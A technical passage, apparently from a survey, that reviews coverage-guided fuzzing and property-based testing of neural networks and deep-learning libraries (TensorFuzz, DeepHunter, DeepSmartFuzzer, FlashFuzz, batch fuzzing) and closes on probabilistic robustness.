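Coverage here is the number of stored vectors, which has no natural maximum and so can't be expressed as a percentage. It also depends on the order in which the inputs arrive. Suppose a single neuron gives 0, 0.9 and 1.8 on three inputs, and $L=1$. In that order, the fuzzer stores 0, rejects 0.9 and stores 1.8, so the coverage is 2. If 0.9 comes first, the fuzzer rejects the other two because both are within 1 of it, and the coverage is 1. A small difference in coverage between two test sets may therefore reflect only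 the order of their inputs.

Finding the exact nearest neighbour among many stored vectors is slow, so TensorFuzz uses a library called FLANN to find an approximate one. An approximate search sometimes misses the nearest vector and returns one further away, so the fuzzer may keep an input that isn't new. Odena and Goodfellow suggest, but didn't test, a distance-sensitive Bloom filter as a faster alternative. This compact data structure only reports whether some stored vector lies within a given distance of the new one, which is all the fuzzer needs. With this filter, the fuzzer would instead occasionally reject an input that is new.

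### Choosing the threshold and the layer

If $L$ is too small, nearly every mutant joins the corpus and the coverage check filters out almost nothing. If it is too large, the corpus stops growing. The corpus includes the input just mutated, so the fuzzer keeps a mutant only if its activations are more than $L$ away from its parent's. The fuzzer therefore can't reach new activations through a series of small changes, because it discards the first one.

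In *DeepSmartFuzzer*, Demir, Eniser and Sen (2019) observed that the threshold used in the original TensorFuzz work was so small for their digit and photograph classifiers that any small mutation could increase coverage. They tuned it separately for each network and ended up with 30², 13² and 11² for three digit classifiers and 3² for a CIFAR10 network. The thresholds are probably written as squares because the software compares squared distances, which would make the actual distances 30, 13, 11 and 3. Reusing the first network's threshold for the last would then make it ten times too large.

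The right threshold also depends on which activations the fuzzer reads. If every activation in a layer of $n$ neurons changes by 0.1, the vector moves by $0.1\sqrt n$, which is 1 for a layer of 100 neurons and 10 for a layer of 10,000. The neurons' scales matter too, because if one neuron ranges from 0 to 100 and the others from 0 to 1, the distance mostly reflects changes in that neuron.

The number of neurons also determines how many vectors the corpus can hold. Stored vectors are more than $L$ apart, so only a limited number fit into the range of values that a layer can produce. Doubling $L$ cuts that number by a factor of about $2^{10}$ (roughly a thousand) with 10 neurons, and about $10^{30}$ with 100. A fuzzer will never fill a space with that many dimensions, so nearest-neighbour coverage doesn't saturate as neuron coverage does.

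Odena and Goodfellow say that choosing which activations to compare takes trial and error. They often got good results from only the logits (the raw scores that the network turns into confidences) or the layer before them. A digit classifier has only ten logits, so comparisons are quick, but logits can't distinguish two inputs that produce the same scores for different reasons. Activations from an earlier layer can, but they also reflect many differences that don't affect the answer. For a network that processes text one character at a time, they used the hidden state after the last character.

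### DeepHunter's image changes

White noise is a poor model of how pictures vary. Cameras produce images that are too dark, blurred or slightly tilted, and testers usually want to know whether a network fails on those too. *DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2018) uses eight kinds of change. Four alter the pixel values (contrast, brightness, blur and noise), and four are affine changes, which move the pixels around (shifting, scaling, shearing and rotating). The fuzzer picks the kind of change and its strength at random.

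Each change is supposed to preserve the label, so a failure is an image that the network classifies differently from its seed. A single mild change rarely makes the label wrong, but a series of them can. A digit rotated by 15 degrees is still readable, whereas six such rotations would turn it on its side. DeepHunter therefore allows only one affine change between an original seed and any image derived from it.

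It allows any number of pixel-value changes, as long as the total stays within a limit. With pixel values from 0 to 255, the rule is

$$L_\infty\le 255\ \text{ if } L_0<\alpha\times\text{size},\qquad L_\infty<\beta\times255\ \text{ otherwise},$$

where size is the number of pixels and the tester sets $\alpha$ and $\beta$ between 0 and 1. Suppose $\alpha=0.02$ and $\beta=0.2$. On a 784-pixel digit, up to 15 pixels may then take any value at all. If more than 15 change, none of them may move by 51 or more. Fifteen freely chosen pixels might be enough to turn one digit into another, but blur, noise and brightness changes are unlikely to do so.

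An affine change would break this rule, because shifting a white digit by even one pixel turns some black pixels white and some white pixels black. After an image has had its affine change, DeepHunter therefore measures later changes from a *reference image*, the original seed with only that affine change applied. If a mutation exceeds the limit, the fuzzer tries another, and after a set number of failures it returns the image unchanged.

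The conference version of *DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2019) reports that up to 98% of the new images kept the meaning of their seeds. "Up to" implies that some settings did worse. Even 2% can be a lot if the network rarely fails. At that rate, 2,000 of 100,000 generated images would have lost their meaning, and these would be the most likely to get a new label. If the fuzzer reported 5,000 failures, as many as 2,000 of them could be false alarms.

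### Seeds by frequency or recency

DeepHunter keeps a pool of image batches and runs the network on a whole batch of mutants at once. If the batch increases coverage, it joins the pool. Images that the network misclassifies go into the failure report and never return to the pool, whereas in TensorFuzz a failing input with new activations can become a seed. Because DeepHunter excludes failures, every image in its pool still has the label of its original seed, so the fuzzer can keep comparing labels from one generation to the next.

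To choose the next batch, DeepHunter counts how often it has already used each one. A batch $B$ that it has fuzzed $f(B)$ times gets the probability

$$P(B)=\begin{cases}1-f(B)/\gamma & \text{if } f(B)<(1-p_{\min})\,\gamma,\\ p_{\min} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With $\gamma=20$ and $p_{\min}=0.1$, a new batch has a probability of 1, a batch used 5 times has 0.75, and a batch used 18 or more times has 0.1. These probabilities don't sum to 1 across the pool, so the program presumably considers batches in turn and accepts each with its own probability. An old batch's probability never falls below 0.1, whereas TensorFuzz's rule soon reduces it to almost zero.

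The fuzzer also decides how many mutants to make from each image in the chosen batch. It estimates how much more the image can change by subtracting the change so far from the largest total change that the limit allows. In the example with $\beta=0.2$, a fresh digit has room for a total change of 39,984. A digit whose pixels have already moved by 10 levels on average has 32,144 left, so it gets fewer mutants. The fuzzer always chooses the type of mutation, such as blur or brightness, at random.

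The 2018 version of DeepHunter offered six coverage criteria, including neuron, multisection and boundary coverage. DeepHunter groups nearby activation values into buckets and ignores a mutant whose values all fall into buckets already reached. This keeps a fine-grained criterion from adding too many mutants to the pool.

A criterion that is too coarse causes the opposite problem. Xie and colleagues fuzzed seven networks for 24 hours under each criterion. On ResNet-20, a CIFAR10 classifier with 2,570 neurons, the run guided by neuron coverage found no failures, while the other five criteria each led to between 6,100 and 7,900. New coverage mattered on this network mainly because it let changes accumulate. Neuron coverage stopped rising after 24 batches, so no new batch could enter the pool after that. Every later mutant was one mild change away from an image already there, which wasn't enough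 to fool the network.

### The 2019 comparison with TensorFuzz and DeepTest

A shorter paper on the tool gives the clearest figures for seed choice. Xie, Chen and colleagues, in *Coverage-guided Fuzzing for Feedforward Neural Networks*, started from 500 digits that LeNet-4 classified correctly and ran the fuzzer for 2,000 iterations, which at 0.24 seconds each takes about eight minutes. Neuron coverage guided every run except the last in this table:

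| How the fuzzer chose seeds | Errors found on LeNet-4 |
|---|---|
| By frequency of use | 2,096 |
| Evenly at random | 2,030 |
| TensorFuzz's recency rule | 680 |
| DeepTest's recency rule | 677 |
| No coverage guidance | 390 |

DeepTest is a 2018 tool for testing driving networks. It applies changes such as blur and shear to road photographs and uses neuron coverage to decide which to keep.

In the table, TensorFuzz and DeepTest appear only as seed-selection rules inside DeepHunter. All the runs used DeepHunter's image changes, and none used nearest-neighbour coverage, which is the main idea in TensorFuzz. DeepHunter's threefold lead therefore shows that preferring recent seeds was a bad choice in this fuzzer, but it is little evidence of how TensorFuzz itself would have done.

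The results also don't show that counting how often each seed has been used is worthwhile. Choosing seeds uniformly at random found only 3% fewer errors than the frequency rule, and the paper gives one count per setting with no repeated runs, so the difference could easily be chance. Most of the gain comes from not concentrating on the newest seeds.

A likely reason is the limit on changes. The newest seed in a line of descent has usually changed the most, so it has the least room left, and a rule that keeps returning to it wastes tries on mutations that the limit forbids. TensorFuzz's unconstrained noise avoids this problem, which may be why Odena and Goodfellow found that recency helped. In their larger 2019 experiments, Xie and colleagues similarly found that choosing seeds for diversity generally mattered more than choosing them for recency, both for coverage and for finding defects.

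In the tool paper, Xie and colleagues also tracked multisection coverage on LeNet-4 and ResNet-20. The frequency and uniform rules did best on both. Fuzzing without any coverage guidance reached higher multisection coverage than either recency rule, which surprised the researchers. Evidently, a poor seed rule can outweigh the benefit of coverage feedback.

The number of errors found also depended on the coverage criterion. With the frequency rule on LeNet-4, neuron coverage led to 2,096 errors, top-$k$ coverage to 2,032, strong neuron activation coverage to 1,858, boundary coverage to 1,743 and multisection coverage to 1,124. But neuron coverage found nothing on ResNet-20 in the 2018 experiments, so a ranking from one small digit classifier shouldn't guide the choice of criterion for another network.

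Quantization stores a network's numbers with fewer bits so that the network can run on a phone. In the abstract printed in the conference programme, Xie and colleagues claim that DeepHunter caught four times as many quantization defects as TensorFuzz in MobileNet, a photograph classifier designed for phones. In the published paper's abstract, they make the general claim without that number.

### DeepSmartFuzzer's game

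TensorFuzz and DeepHunter both pick mutations at random, whereas DeepSmartFuzzer tries to learn which mutations increase coverage. Demir and colleagues, who published the final version in 2020, treat the choice of mutation as a game. They divide the image into a three-by-three grid. Player I picks a region, and player II picks a change to its contrast, brightness or blur. The fuzzer applies the same move to every image in a batch, and then player I picks again. The two players cooperate, as in the experiments with the earlier game.

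The reward is the coverage that the mutated batch $B'$ would add to the current test set $T$:

$$R=\text{coverage}(T\cup B')-\text{coverage}(T).$$

If the test set covers 40% and would cover 41.5% with the new batch, the reward for the move is 1.5 points. Monte Carlo tree search uses these rewards to choose which regions and mutations to try next. The search keeps the best batch found anywhere in the tree. If that batch increases coverage at all, the fuzzer adds the whole batch to the test set, because sorting the useful images from the rest would take extra time.

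A game ends when the images have moved too far from their seeds, and Demir and colleagues reuse DeepHunter's limits, though the tester can use other distances. The search also stops eight levels down the tree, which allows four regions and four mutations. At each level, it runs 25 iterations before committing to the branch with the highest average reward.

The simulation step is shorter than usual. Wicker and colleagues' game gives a reward only at the end, but here every complete move, meaning a region and a mutation, has its own coverage gain, so the simulation stops as soon as it has completed one move. Each iteration takes little compute, but it doesn't measure gains that would appear only two or three moves later.

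The search budget is small for a tree this wide. An illustration in the paper numbers the mutations up to 29, presumably because each type comes in several strengths. Nine regions and 30 mutations give 270 possible moves and more than 5 billion sequences of four moves, but eight levels of 25 iterations allow only about 200 tries. When choosing among 30 mutations, the search can barely try each one once, so it often commits to a mutation it has tried only once.

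If no move earns any reward, the search has no feedback to guide it and behaves like a random search. Demir and colleagues saw this on LeNet-1, where none of the fuzzers increased neuron coverage. They suggest designing a more informative reward but leave that for later work.

### How much coverage the game gained

Demir and colleagues compared DeepSmartFuzzer with TensorFuzz and DeepHunter on three digit classifiers and on a CIFAR10 network with the design that Wicker and colleagues had used. They ran each fuzzer three times under each of five criteria, for 60 runs per fuzzer. Each run aimed to produce about 1,000 new inputs. These are the average increases on LeNet-5, the largest of the digit classifiers. The first four rows are in percentage points, and the last is a count of new activation vectors:

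| Criterion | DeepHunter | TensorFuzz | DeepSmartFuzzer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 0.51 | 0.13 | 2.16 |
| Multisection coverage | 1.77 | 0.75 | 1.99 |
| Boundary coverage | 6.23 | 0.13 | 7.82 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 8.40 | 0 | 9.03 |
| Nearest-neighbour coverage | 19 | 1.3 | 76 |

Across 20 combinations of network and criterion, DeepSmartFuzzer had a higher average than DeepHunter in 17, the same average in two and a lower one in one. The advantage was largest under nearest-neighbour coverage. On LeNet-1, DeepSmartFuzzer found 205 new vectors and DeepHunter found 29; on CIFAR10, they found 42 and 16. Under strong neuron activation coverage, all four differences were smaller than the spread between DeepSmartFuzzer's own runs, although it used fewer inputs than DeepHunter. A variant that groups similar images into the same batch did better than the standard version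 on some CIFAR10 measures but much worse on LeNet-1's nearest-neighbour coverage (111 new vectors against 205).

TensorFuzz's figures are so low because it produced very few inputs, averaging 1.3 in two hours on LeNet-5 under its own criterion. Demir and colleagues had raised the threshold so that small mutations, the kind TensorFuzz's noise produces, would no longer count. They also gave the other fuzzers up to 24 hours where progress was slow, but kept TensorFuzz to the original limit because it adds inputs one at a time and might have needed days.

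When TensorFuzz did find inputs, it often needed few of them to raise coverage. On CIFAR10, it raised boundary coverage by 1.54 points with 21 inputs, while DeepSmartFuzzer needed 320 inputs to raise it by 2.39 points and DeepHunter needed 1,032 for the same gain. A fuzzer that adds whole batches also adds many inputs that don't increase coverage.

A different problem with the DeepHunter comparison is that Demir and colleagues wrote their own version of the tool because, they say, the original wasn't publicly available. The tool paper by Xie and colleagues gives an address for the code, but the experiments may have come first. Any mistake or poor setting in the new version would favour DeepSmartFuzzer, and the paper doesn't show how closely their version matches the original.

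Demir and colleagues also report that DeepSmartFuzzer's advantage over TensorFuzz (p < 0.001) and DeepHunter (p = 0.007) is statistically significant. Their tests pool all 60 runs, which mixes percentage points with counts of vectors. If they used the raw figures, nearest-neighbour coverage alone accounts for about 96% of the average difference from DeepHunter, so the result would provide very little evidence about the other four criteria.

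Even there, it isn't clear that the tree search caused the improvement. DeepHunter changes the whole image at once, while DeepSmartFuzzer changes one region at a time, so the two fuzzers differ in their mutations as well as in how they choose them. Changing regions separately produces combinations that no change to the whole image can, such as a dark corner beside a blurred centre. Comparison with a fuzzer that picked regions and mutations at random would separate the two effects, but the paper doesn't include one. Because the search gets so few tries, such a fuzzer might do nearly as well.

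### Two games with different aims

Unlike the game that Wicker and colleagues designed, which searches for the nearest failure, DeepSmartFuzzer searches for varied inputs, and any distance within the limit is equally good. Its search needs the network's activations but no labels, because it never checks whether the network's answer is right.

The two games can rank the same images in opposite orders. Suppose changing two pixels of a 4 makes the network answer "9", with activations close to those of a 9 already in the test set. This image is an excellent result in the earlier game but earns almost no reward in DeepSmartFuzzer's. Now suppose darkening one region of the 4 produces activations unlike any seen before, while the network still answers "4". DeepSmartFuzzer gives this image a high reward, but in the earlier game it is only a position that hasn't yet produced a failure.

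Each method's moves suit its aim. Demir and colleagues choose from only nine regions, so they don't need SIFT to find a starting point, but changing a ninth of the image at a time is far too coarse to locate the nearest adversarial example.

Some of DeepSmartFuzzer's inputs do fool the network. In the 2019 preprint, Demir and colleagues report that about 18% of the inputs for LeNet-1 were adversarial when nearest-neighbour coverage guided the search and 17% with multisection coverage, but only 6% with boundary or strong neuron activation coverage. They give no such figures for DeepHunter or TensorFuzz, and the 2020 version omits the experiment, so it is unknown whether DeepSmartFuzzer's extra coverage came with more failures.

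## What does property-based testing add to fuzzing?

Property-based testing gives the fuzzer a definition of failure. The tester writes a property that defines which inputs count as failures, and the fuzzer uses a coverage criterion to choose which mutated inputs to keep exploring. DeepSmartFuzzer uses only coverage. It collects inputs that produce new activations and never checks the network's answers. QuickCheck checks a property on every input, but it generates each input independently, so it doesn't use passing inputs to produce new ones. A tool that combines the two methods can build on inputs that pass and still report the ones that fail.

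The property can describe only part of what makes an output correct. Mangal, Nori and Orso point out in *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling* that people use neural networks precisely when nobody can write down what a correct answer is. Many programmers fall back on "golden tests", which compare a program's output with one saved earlier. Turner (2019) says in *Introducing Hypothesis GU Funcs, an Open Source Python Package for Unit Testing* that scientists write them for machine-learning code because they see few alternatives. But a golden test covers only the saved inputs, and if the saved output was wrong, the test passes only when the program repeats the mistake.

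### Four properties for a network

Write $f(x)$ for the network's numerical outputs and $N(x)$ for the class it picks. Four properties cover most of what testers check:

1. *The output is finite.* For every valid input $x$ and every output $i$, $|f_i(x)|<\infty$, and $f_i(x)$ is never NaN.
2. *The label is stable in a small region.* If $\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon$, then $N(x')=N(x)$.
3. *Two versions of a model agree.* For example, $N_{32}(x)=N_{16}(x)$, where the second version stores its numbers in 16 bits instead of 32.
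4. *A metamorphic relation holds.* For a change $T$ that shouldn't matter, such as multiplying every pixel by 0.9, $N(T(x))=N(x)$. For a network that steers a car, the tester might require $|f(T(x))-f(x)|\le 3$ degrees.

The finiteness property applies to any input, even pure noise, because no input should produce NaN. Neither this property nor agreement between models needs a label, but checking agreement, like DeepXplore, misses mistakes that the models share. Stability and metamorphic relations depend on the tester being right that the change is harmless. Metamorphic relations can cover changes that a distance limit would forbid, such as shifting a digit by one pixel.

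A network that labels every picture "7" satisfies all four properties, because its outputs are finite, its label never changes, and its 16-bit copy also outputs "7". The properties are therefore useful only alongside an ordinary accuracy test on labelled data.

### The 2018 experiments

In the 2018 preprint, Odena and Goodfellow tested three properties, the first being that a network's values stay finite. They trained a digit classifier with a deliberately unsafe version of cross-entropy, the formula that scores a classifier's confidences during training. The classifier reached 98% accuracy, and no image in MNIST produced a numerical error. TensorFuzz still found a non-finite value in all ten runs, while random search found none in ten trials of 100,000 samples each.

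Faults like this can stay hidden because they need extreme values. A classifier usually turns its raw scores $z_c$ into confidences by calculating $e^{z_c}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. In 32-bit arithmetic, $e^{89}$ is too large to store and becomes infinity, so a raw score of 89 leads to infinity divided by infinity, which is NaN. If ordinary digits never produce a score above 40, no test set of ordinary digits will reveal the problem. (The standard remedy is to subtract the largest score from all of them first.)

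Odena and Goodfellow argue that a gradient wouldn't obviously help find NaNs, because there is no simple measure of how close an ordinary number is to NaN. This is true when the tester has no idea where the fault lies, but a tester who suspects overflow could follow the gradient that raises the largest score.

The second experiment tested whether another digit classifier, trained in 32-bit arithmetic, gave the same answers after its weights and activations were cut to 16 bits. The two versions agreed on all 10,000 test images. TensorFuzz then searched for disagreements within an $L_\infty$ distance of 0.4 from individual test images, measuring coverage only from the 32-bit version's activations. It found one for about 70% of the images tried. Random search with the same number of mutations found no new disagreements.

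The 70% figure may be based on very few images. The preprint plots ten runs. If those were all the runs, 7 successes out of 10 would be compatible with a true rate between about 35% and 93%.

These disagreements also reveal as much about the original network as about the 16-bit copy. The usual 16-bit format keeps only about three significant digits, so raw scores of 12.341 and 12.343 become the same number. Rounding that small changes the answer only when two classes are almost tied. So if the two versions disagree near a clear 4, the 32-bit version is probably also close to switching from "4" to another digit there, which is a near-violation of the stability property.

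The third experiment used a language model that produces text one character at a time. Odena and Goodfellow trained it on a small collection of Shakespeare and gave it an opening string to continue. They required that the model not repeat a word too many times in a row and not produce any of ten banned words. TensorFuzz and random search each ran for 24 hours. Both made the model repeat words too many times, but TensorFuzz got the model to produce six of the banned words, while random search got only one.

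The model picks each character partly at random, so Odena and Goodfellow reset the random-number generator to the same value before every attempt. This makes failures repeatable, but each failure depends on both the opening string and that one sequence of random choices, and the same string might be harmless with another sequence. They ran each method once, so it's hard to tell how much of the difference between six words and one was luck.

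None of the three comparisons shows why TensorFuzz beat random search. Odena and Goodfellow don't say whether random search could mutate inputs it had already mutated. If it always started from the original seeds, its noise never built up, and TensorFuzz may have won only because it mutated the same input many times. Comparing TensorFuzz with a baseline that randomly chose which mutants to keep for further mutation would show how much the coverage check contributed.

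### Faults in other people's code

The 2019 conference version of TensorFuzz, which Odena and Goodfellow wrote with Catherine Olsson and David Andersen, makes the link to property-based testing explicit. In this version, they also applied the system to different tasks, finding broken loss functions in popular GitHub repositories and improving TensorFlow's performance.

A loss function, such as cross-entropy, is the formula that training is meant to minimise. A natural property to test is that the loss stays finite for any scores the network could produce. If it doesn't, a single batch can turn the gradient into NaN, and the next update can spread NaN through the weights and ruin the training run. The 2019 result is better evidence of practical value than the 2018 experiment with NaN, because nobody had planted these faults for the fuzzer to find.

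Performance work needs a different property, which is that a faster version of some code should give the same results as the slower one. Turner describes this as a typical property for numerical code. A public copy of Odena and Goodfellow's code includes examples for numerical errors, broken loss functions and quantized models, though its guide still describes the tool as a prototype.

### Model faults and library bugs

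A wrong output can come from the trained model, from the program that builds or trains it, or from the library that does the arithmetic. The repair is different in each case:

| Where the fault lies | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | A slightly darker 4 gets the label "9" | Retrain, or collect better data |
| Training program | An unsafe loss formula produces NaN | Rewrite the formula |
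| Library | A function crashes on a valid input | The library's developers fix it |

Rerunning the same weights and input on another device or library helps distinguish a model fault from a library bug. If the wrong label persists, the fault is probably in the weights. If it disappears, the library may have a bug, or the scores of two classes may be so close that harmless rounding changes which one is higher.

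In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Testing Deep Learning Library APIs*, Qin, Naziri and colleagues (2025) fuzzed the PyTorch and TensorFlow libraries. Ordinary code coverage, which is useless for a single network, works for these libraries because their functions branch to handle many types and sizes of data.

Qin and colleagues used libFuzzer, which produces raw bytes. A small program called a harness must turn these bytes into valid function arguments. In one harness, the first byte selects a number format, the next sets how many dimensions the array has, and later bytes supply the length of each dimension and the array's values. Writing harnesses by hand for every function would take too long, so the researchers had a language model write them from the library's documentation. Their tool, FlashFuzz, covers 1,151 PyTorch functions and 662 TensorFlow functions.

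FlashFuzz detects crashes and also checks the property that the same call gives matching results on a CPU and a GPU. A call fails if the results differ by more than a set tolerance (1% relative, 0.001 absolute) or if only one device raises an error. In eight hours per function, FlashFuzz found 42 previously unknown bugs, 20 in PyTorch and 22 in TensorFlow. Developers had confirmed all but one, which was still pending, and fixed eight. Fourteen of the 42 were inconsistencies between CPU and GPU, and most of the others were crashes.

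One of the bugs is in a PyTorch function that lists combinations of elements. For combinations of length 10 from 11 numbers, with repeats allowed, it should return 184,756 results, but it first builds all $11^{10}$ ordered sequences, about 26 billion, and the program runs out of memory or hangs. Retraining a model would not fix this bug, and testing a trained classifier would be unlikely to find it, because most classifiers never call the function.

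Turner gives a smaller example from property-based testing. NumPy, a widely used library for numerical Python, can process a whole stack of arrays in one function call, and the result should match that of looping over the stack. By testing this and similar properties, his team at Uber found bugs in NumPy that other people had already reported.

### Many specifications in one pass

Zhang and Sui (2026), in *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks*, return to faults in trained models and test many properties together. Each of their specifications pairs an input constraint with an output property. The constraint gives every input value $x_d$ a lower bound $l_d$ and an upper bound $u_d$. In their experiments, the output property requires the right class $c^*$ to keep the highest score:

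$$l_d\le x_d\le u_d\ \text{ for every } d,\qquad \min_{c\ne c^*}\big(f_{c^*}(x)-f_c(x)\big)>0.$$

The input bounds and the property check are built into the network as layers that training doesn't change. The first layer moves any value outside its bounds to the nearest allowed value. The original network then runs as usual, and the last layer calculates the margin and outputs whether the property held. If the right class scores 5.1 and its best rival 4.8, the margin is 0.3 and the input passes.

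A graphics processor can run a batch of images through this combined model in one pass, each with its own bounds and correct class. All the specifications in a batch must be for the same network. The fuzzer can read them from VNNLib files, the format VNN-COMP uses, so a tester can give the same problem to a fuzzer and a verifier.

The bounds also set the size of each mutation. For a scale factor $s$, the step for value $d$ is

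$$\text{step}_d=s\,(u_d-l_d).$$

With $s=0.1$, a value with a range of 1 moves in steps of 0.1 and a value with a range of 0.02 moves in steps of 0.002, so both take ten steps to cross their range. A simpler version uses the average range for every value, here 0.51, which makes the common step 0.051. The first value would then need about 20 steps to cross its range, but one full step would take the second value to a limit from anywhere, because the step is more than twice its range. The scale also grows each time the fuzzer picks the same seed, from 10% of the range on the first pick to 19% on the second and 65% on the tenth.

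On average, half of the fuzzer's mutations follow the network's gradient. The rest add random noise or push values towards their bounds. The method needs white-box access because it uses gradients, although Zhang and Sui call it grey-box.

Unlike TensorFuzz, this fuzzer uses the property to choose seeds as well as to check outputs. Each input gets a weight of 10 if it activates a new neuron and 100 if it violates the property, and the fuzzer picks seeds in proportion to their weight. With one violating seed and five that only activated new neurons, the fuzzer picks the violating seed two thirds of the time.

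### What the violation counts measure

Zhang and Sui tested six networks on more than 400 specifications, using traffic signs and two collections of small photographs, CIFAR100 and TinyImageNet. They claim up to 40 times the throughput of a one-input-at-a-time fuzzer and 4 times the violations. These are the results with a separate step size for each value:

| Images | Specifications | Inputs per second, baseline | Inputs per second, batch | Violations, baseline | Violations, batch |
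|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | about 45 | 79.6 | 417.9 | 19,229 | 75,208 |
| CIFAR100 | 199 | 15.2 | 524.0 | 14,562 | 61,527 |
| TinyImageNet | 199 | 10.9 | 430.7 | 16,890 | 25,274 |

The throughput gain ranges from 5 to 40 times. The batch fuzzer found about four times as many violations on two of the three image sets, but only 1.5 times as many on TinyImageNet.

Zhang and Sui's abstract reports the fourfold gain "under the same time budget", but in this table the baseline ran for much longer. It spent a minute on each specification, more than three hours in all for TinyImageNet, while the batch fuzzer spent a minute on all 199 together. The ratio of the batch fuzzer's violations to the baseline's therefore depends heavily on when the comparison stops. The gaps that Zhang and Sui report at fixed times imply that the baseline had found about 9,400 violations on TinyImageNet after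 an hour, which would make the ratio 2.7 instead of 1.5.

For traffic signs, the reported numbers conflict. The same calculation gives the baseline about 40,600 violations after an hour, more than twice its total in the table. If the higher figure is right, the lead is 1.9 times, not 3.9 times.

A bigger problem is that Zhang and Sui count failing inputs rather than failing specifications. At 417.9 inputs per second, testing the three traffic-sign networks for a minute each takes about 75,200 inputs in total, and the fuzzer recorded 75,208 violations. The same calculation gives about 62,900 inputs against 61,527 violations for CIFAR100, and about 25,800 against 25,274 for TinyImageNet. So almost every input the batch fuzzer generated seems to have counted as a violation. The seed weights would explain this, because the fuzzer keeps returning to an image once it fails, and a small change to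 a failing image usually produces another failing image.

The violation count is then mostly another measure of speed. One fragile image could produce thousands of violations while 198 other images passed, and a developer would learn little from the extra violations.

The baseline, which Zhang and Sui wrote themselves, is also slower than it needed to be because it runs one input at a time on a large GPU built to run many at once. TensorFuzz and DeepHunter already evaluate inputs in batches. Zhang and Sui left TensorFuzz out because its mutation and coverage code runs outside the GPU and nobody has maintained the tool since 2019.

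In their experiments, with a minute per run and five runs per setting, batches of any size beat single inputs. But on CIFAR100, each specification yielded fewer violations as the batch grew from 10 to 50 to 99, because each got fewer attempts. Separate step sizes made less difference than batching. At a scale of 0.05 on TinyImageNet, they produced 38% more violations than a common step size, but at 0.3 they produced 16% fewer.

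### What the combination can't do

No tool can detect that a property is wrong. Mirroring a photograph of a cat keeps its label, but mirroring a "turn left" sign makes it a "turn right" sign. A fuzzer that assumes mirroring always preserves the label would report thousands of failures in a network that classifies every sign correctly. Too strict a tolerance also produces false failures. PyTorch's developers rejected four of the reports from Qin and colleagues, in some cases because they considered the difference between CPU and GPU results acceptable.

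The tool also cannot guarantee that a changed image keeps its label. The first layer in Zhang and Sui's combined model keeps each pixel within its bounds. As with any distance limit, tighter bounds make a changed label rarer but cause the tool to miss failures further from the original image.

Shrinking a failing input is harder too, because a tool can't delete pixels from a fixed-size image as it can delete numbers from a list. The nearest equivalent is to restore changed pixels to their original values one at a time, keeping each restoration if the network still fails. For a 784-pixel image of a digit with noise in every pixel, one pass takes 784 tests. The result also depends on the order in which pixels are restored, because restoring one may make another essential to the failure.

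The tester could instead move every pixel gradually back towards its value in the seed image and keep the version closest to the seed that still fails. Either way, the change gets smaller, but the tester can't tell from a dozen leftover grey pixels why the network classified the image as a "9". Text is easier to shrink because a tool can delete characters from an opening string.

### Robustness as a probability

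A property that must hold for every input fails on a single counterexample, however unlikely. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, consider this too strict for a network that nobody is attacking. For example, a property might require any two images within a distance $\delta$ to get the same label. A picture of a 1 can fade into a picture of a 7 in steps smaller than $\delta$, and if no step may change the label, the 7 must get the label "1". Only a classifier that gives every image the same label can satisfy this property everywhere.

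Their alternative allows some exceptions:

$$\Pr_{x,x'\sim D}\Big(\|f(x')-f(x)\|\le k\,\|x'-x\|\ \Big|\ \|x'-x\|\le\delta\Big)\ge 1-\epsilon.$$

$D$ describes which inputs the network is likely to receive, $f(x)$ is the network's list of confidences, and the vertical bar means "given that". The formula requires a Lipschitz condition to hold for most pairs of nearby inputs instead of all. If 3 in 1,000 nearby pairs violate the condition, the network passes with $\epsilon=0.01$ and fails with $\epsilon=0.001$. The definition limits how much the confidences change, but a small change can still flip the label when two classes are nearly tied.

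To check the condition, Mangal and colleagues propose the following steps:

1. Join two copies of the network side by side, so that one input to the joint network is a pair of images.
2. Calculate which regions of pairs might break the limit. This step, abstract interpretation, may include harmless pairs but never leaves out a harmful one.
3. Draw random pairs from those regions, discard any that are more than $\delta$ apart, and weight the rest by how likely they are under $D$.
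4. Add up the estimated probability of a violation and compare it with $\epsilon$.

The method was published before it was tested on real networks. The hardest part may be specifying the input distribution $D$, because nobody has a formula for which photographs a camera will take. The paper suggests using a standard distribution when the true one is unknown. But if every pixel is drawn uniformly at random, almost every picture looks like static, and a network's good score on static is little evidence that it will do well on road signs. Two photographs drawn independently are also almost never within a small distance of each other.

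A more common definition starts from one image and asks how often a random change leaves its label alone. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, writes it in a form equivalent to

$$PR(x,\gamma)=\Pr\big(N(x')=N(x)\big),$$

where $x'$ is a randomly changed copy of $x$ within distance $\gamma$. Averaging this over likely inputs gives a score for the whole network. A tester can estimate it by adding noise to an image 10,000 times and counting the changed labels. The result depends on the kind of change, so a network might score 99.9% for noise and 80% for blur.

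A network's probabilistic robustness can differ greatly from its worst-case robustness. The small digit classifier that Szegedy and colleagues tested in 2013 had excellent probabilistic robustness to mild random noise but very poor worst-case robustness, because smaller, deliberately chosen changes made it fail.

One counterexample also doesn't disprove a probabilistic property because, as Mangal and colleagues point out, failures may still be rare enough for the property to hold. A fuzzer's failure rate doesn't disprove it either, because the fuzzer selects for unusual inputs. TensorFuzz found disagreements near 70% of the digits it tried, but the two versions of the network agreed on all 10,000 test images, so the true rate of disagreement on images like those is probably below 0.03%.

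Plain sampling gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, but it needs many samples when failures are rare. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 inputs fail, a tester needs about 3,000 samples without a failure. For 1 in a million, the tester needs about 3 million.

Several of the methods that Zhao lists reduce the number of tests needed with *multilevel splitting*, which works somewhat like a fuzzer. The program draws random changes, keeps the 10% that brought the network closest to a mistake, makes new random changes around those, and repeats. If it takes six rounds until all the changes it keeps cause mistakes, the estimated failure rate is $0.1^6$, or one in a million. Unlike a fuzzer, the method records the fraction kept in each round, so it can estimate a probability.

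Zhao found no standard benchmark for comparing such estimates. He recommends probabilistic robustness for systems in ordinary use, where the aim is to keep the risk below an acceptable level. For security, he recommends worst-case robustness, because an attacker may be able to choose an input that would turn up by chance only once in a million tries.

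## How are test inputs generated from a grammar?

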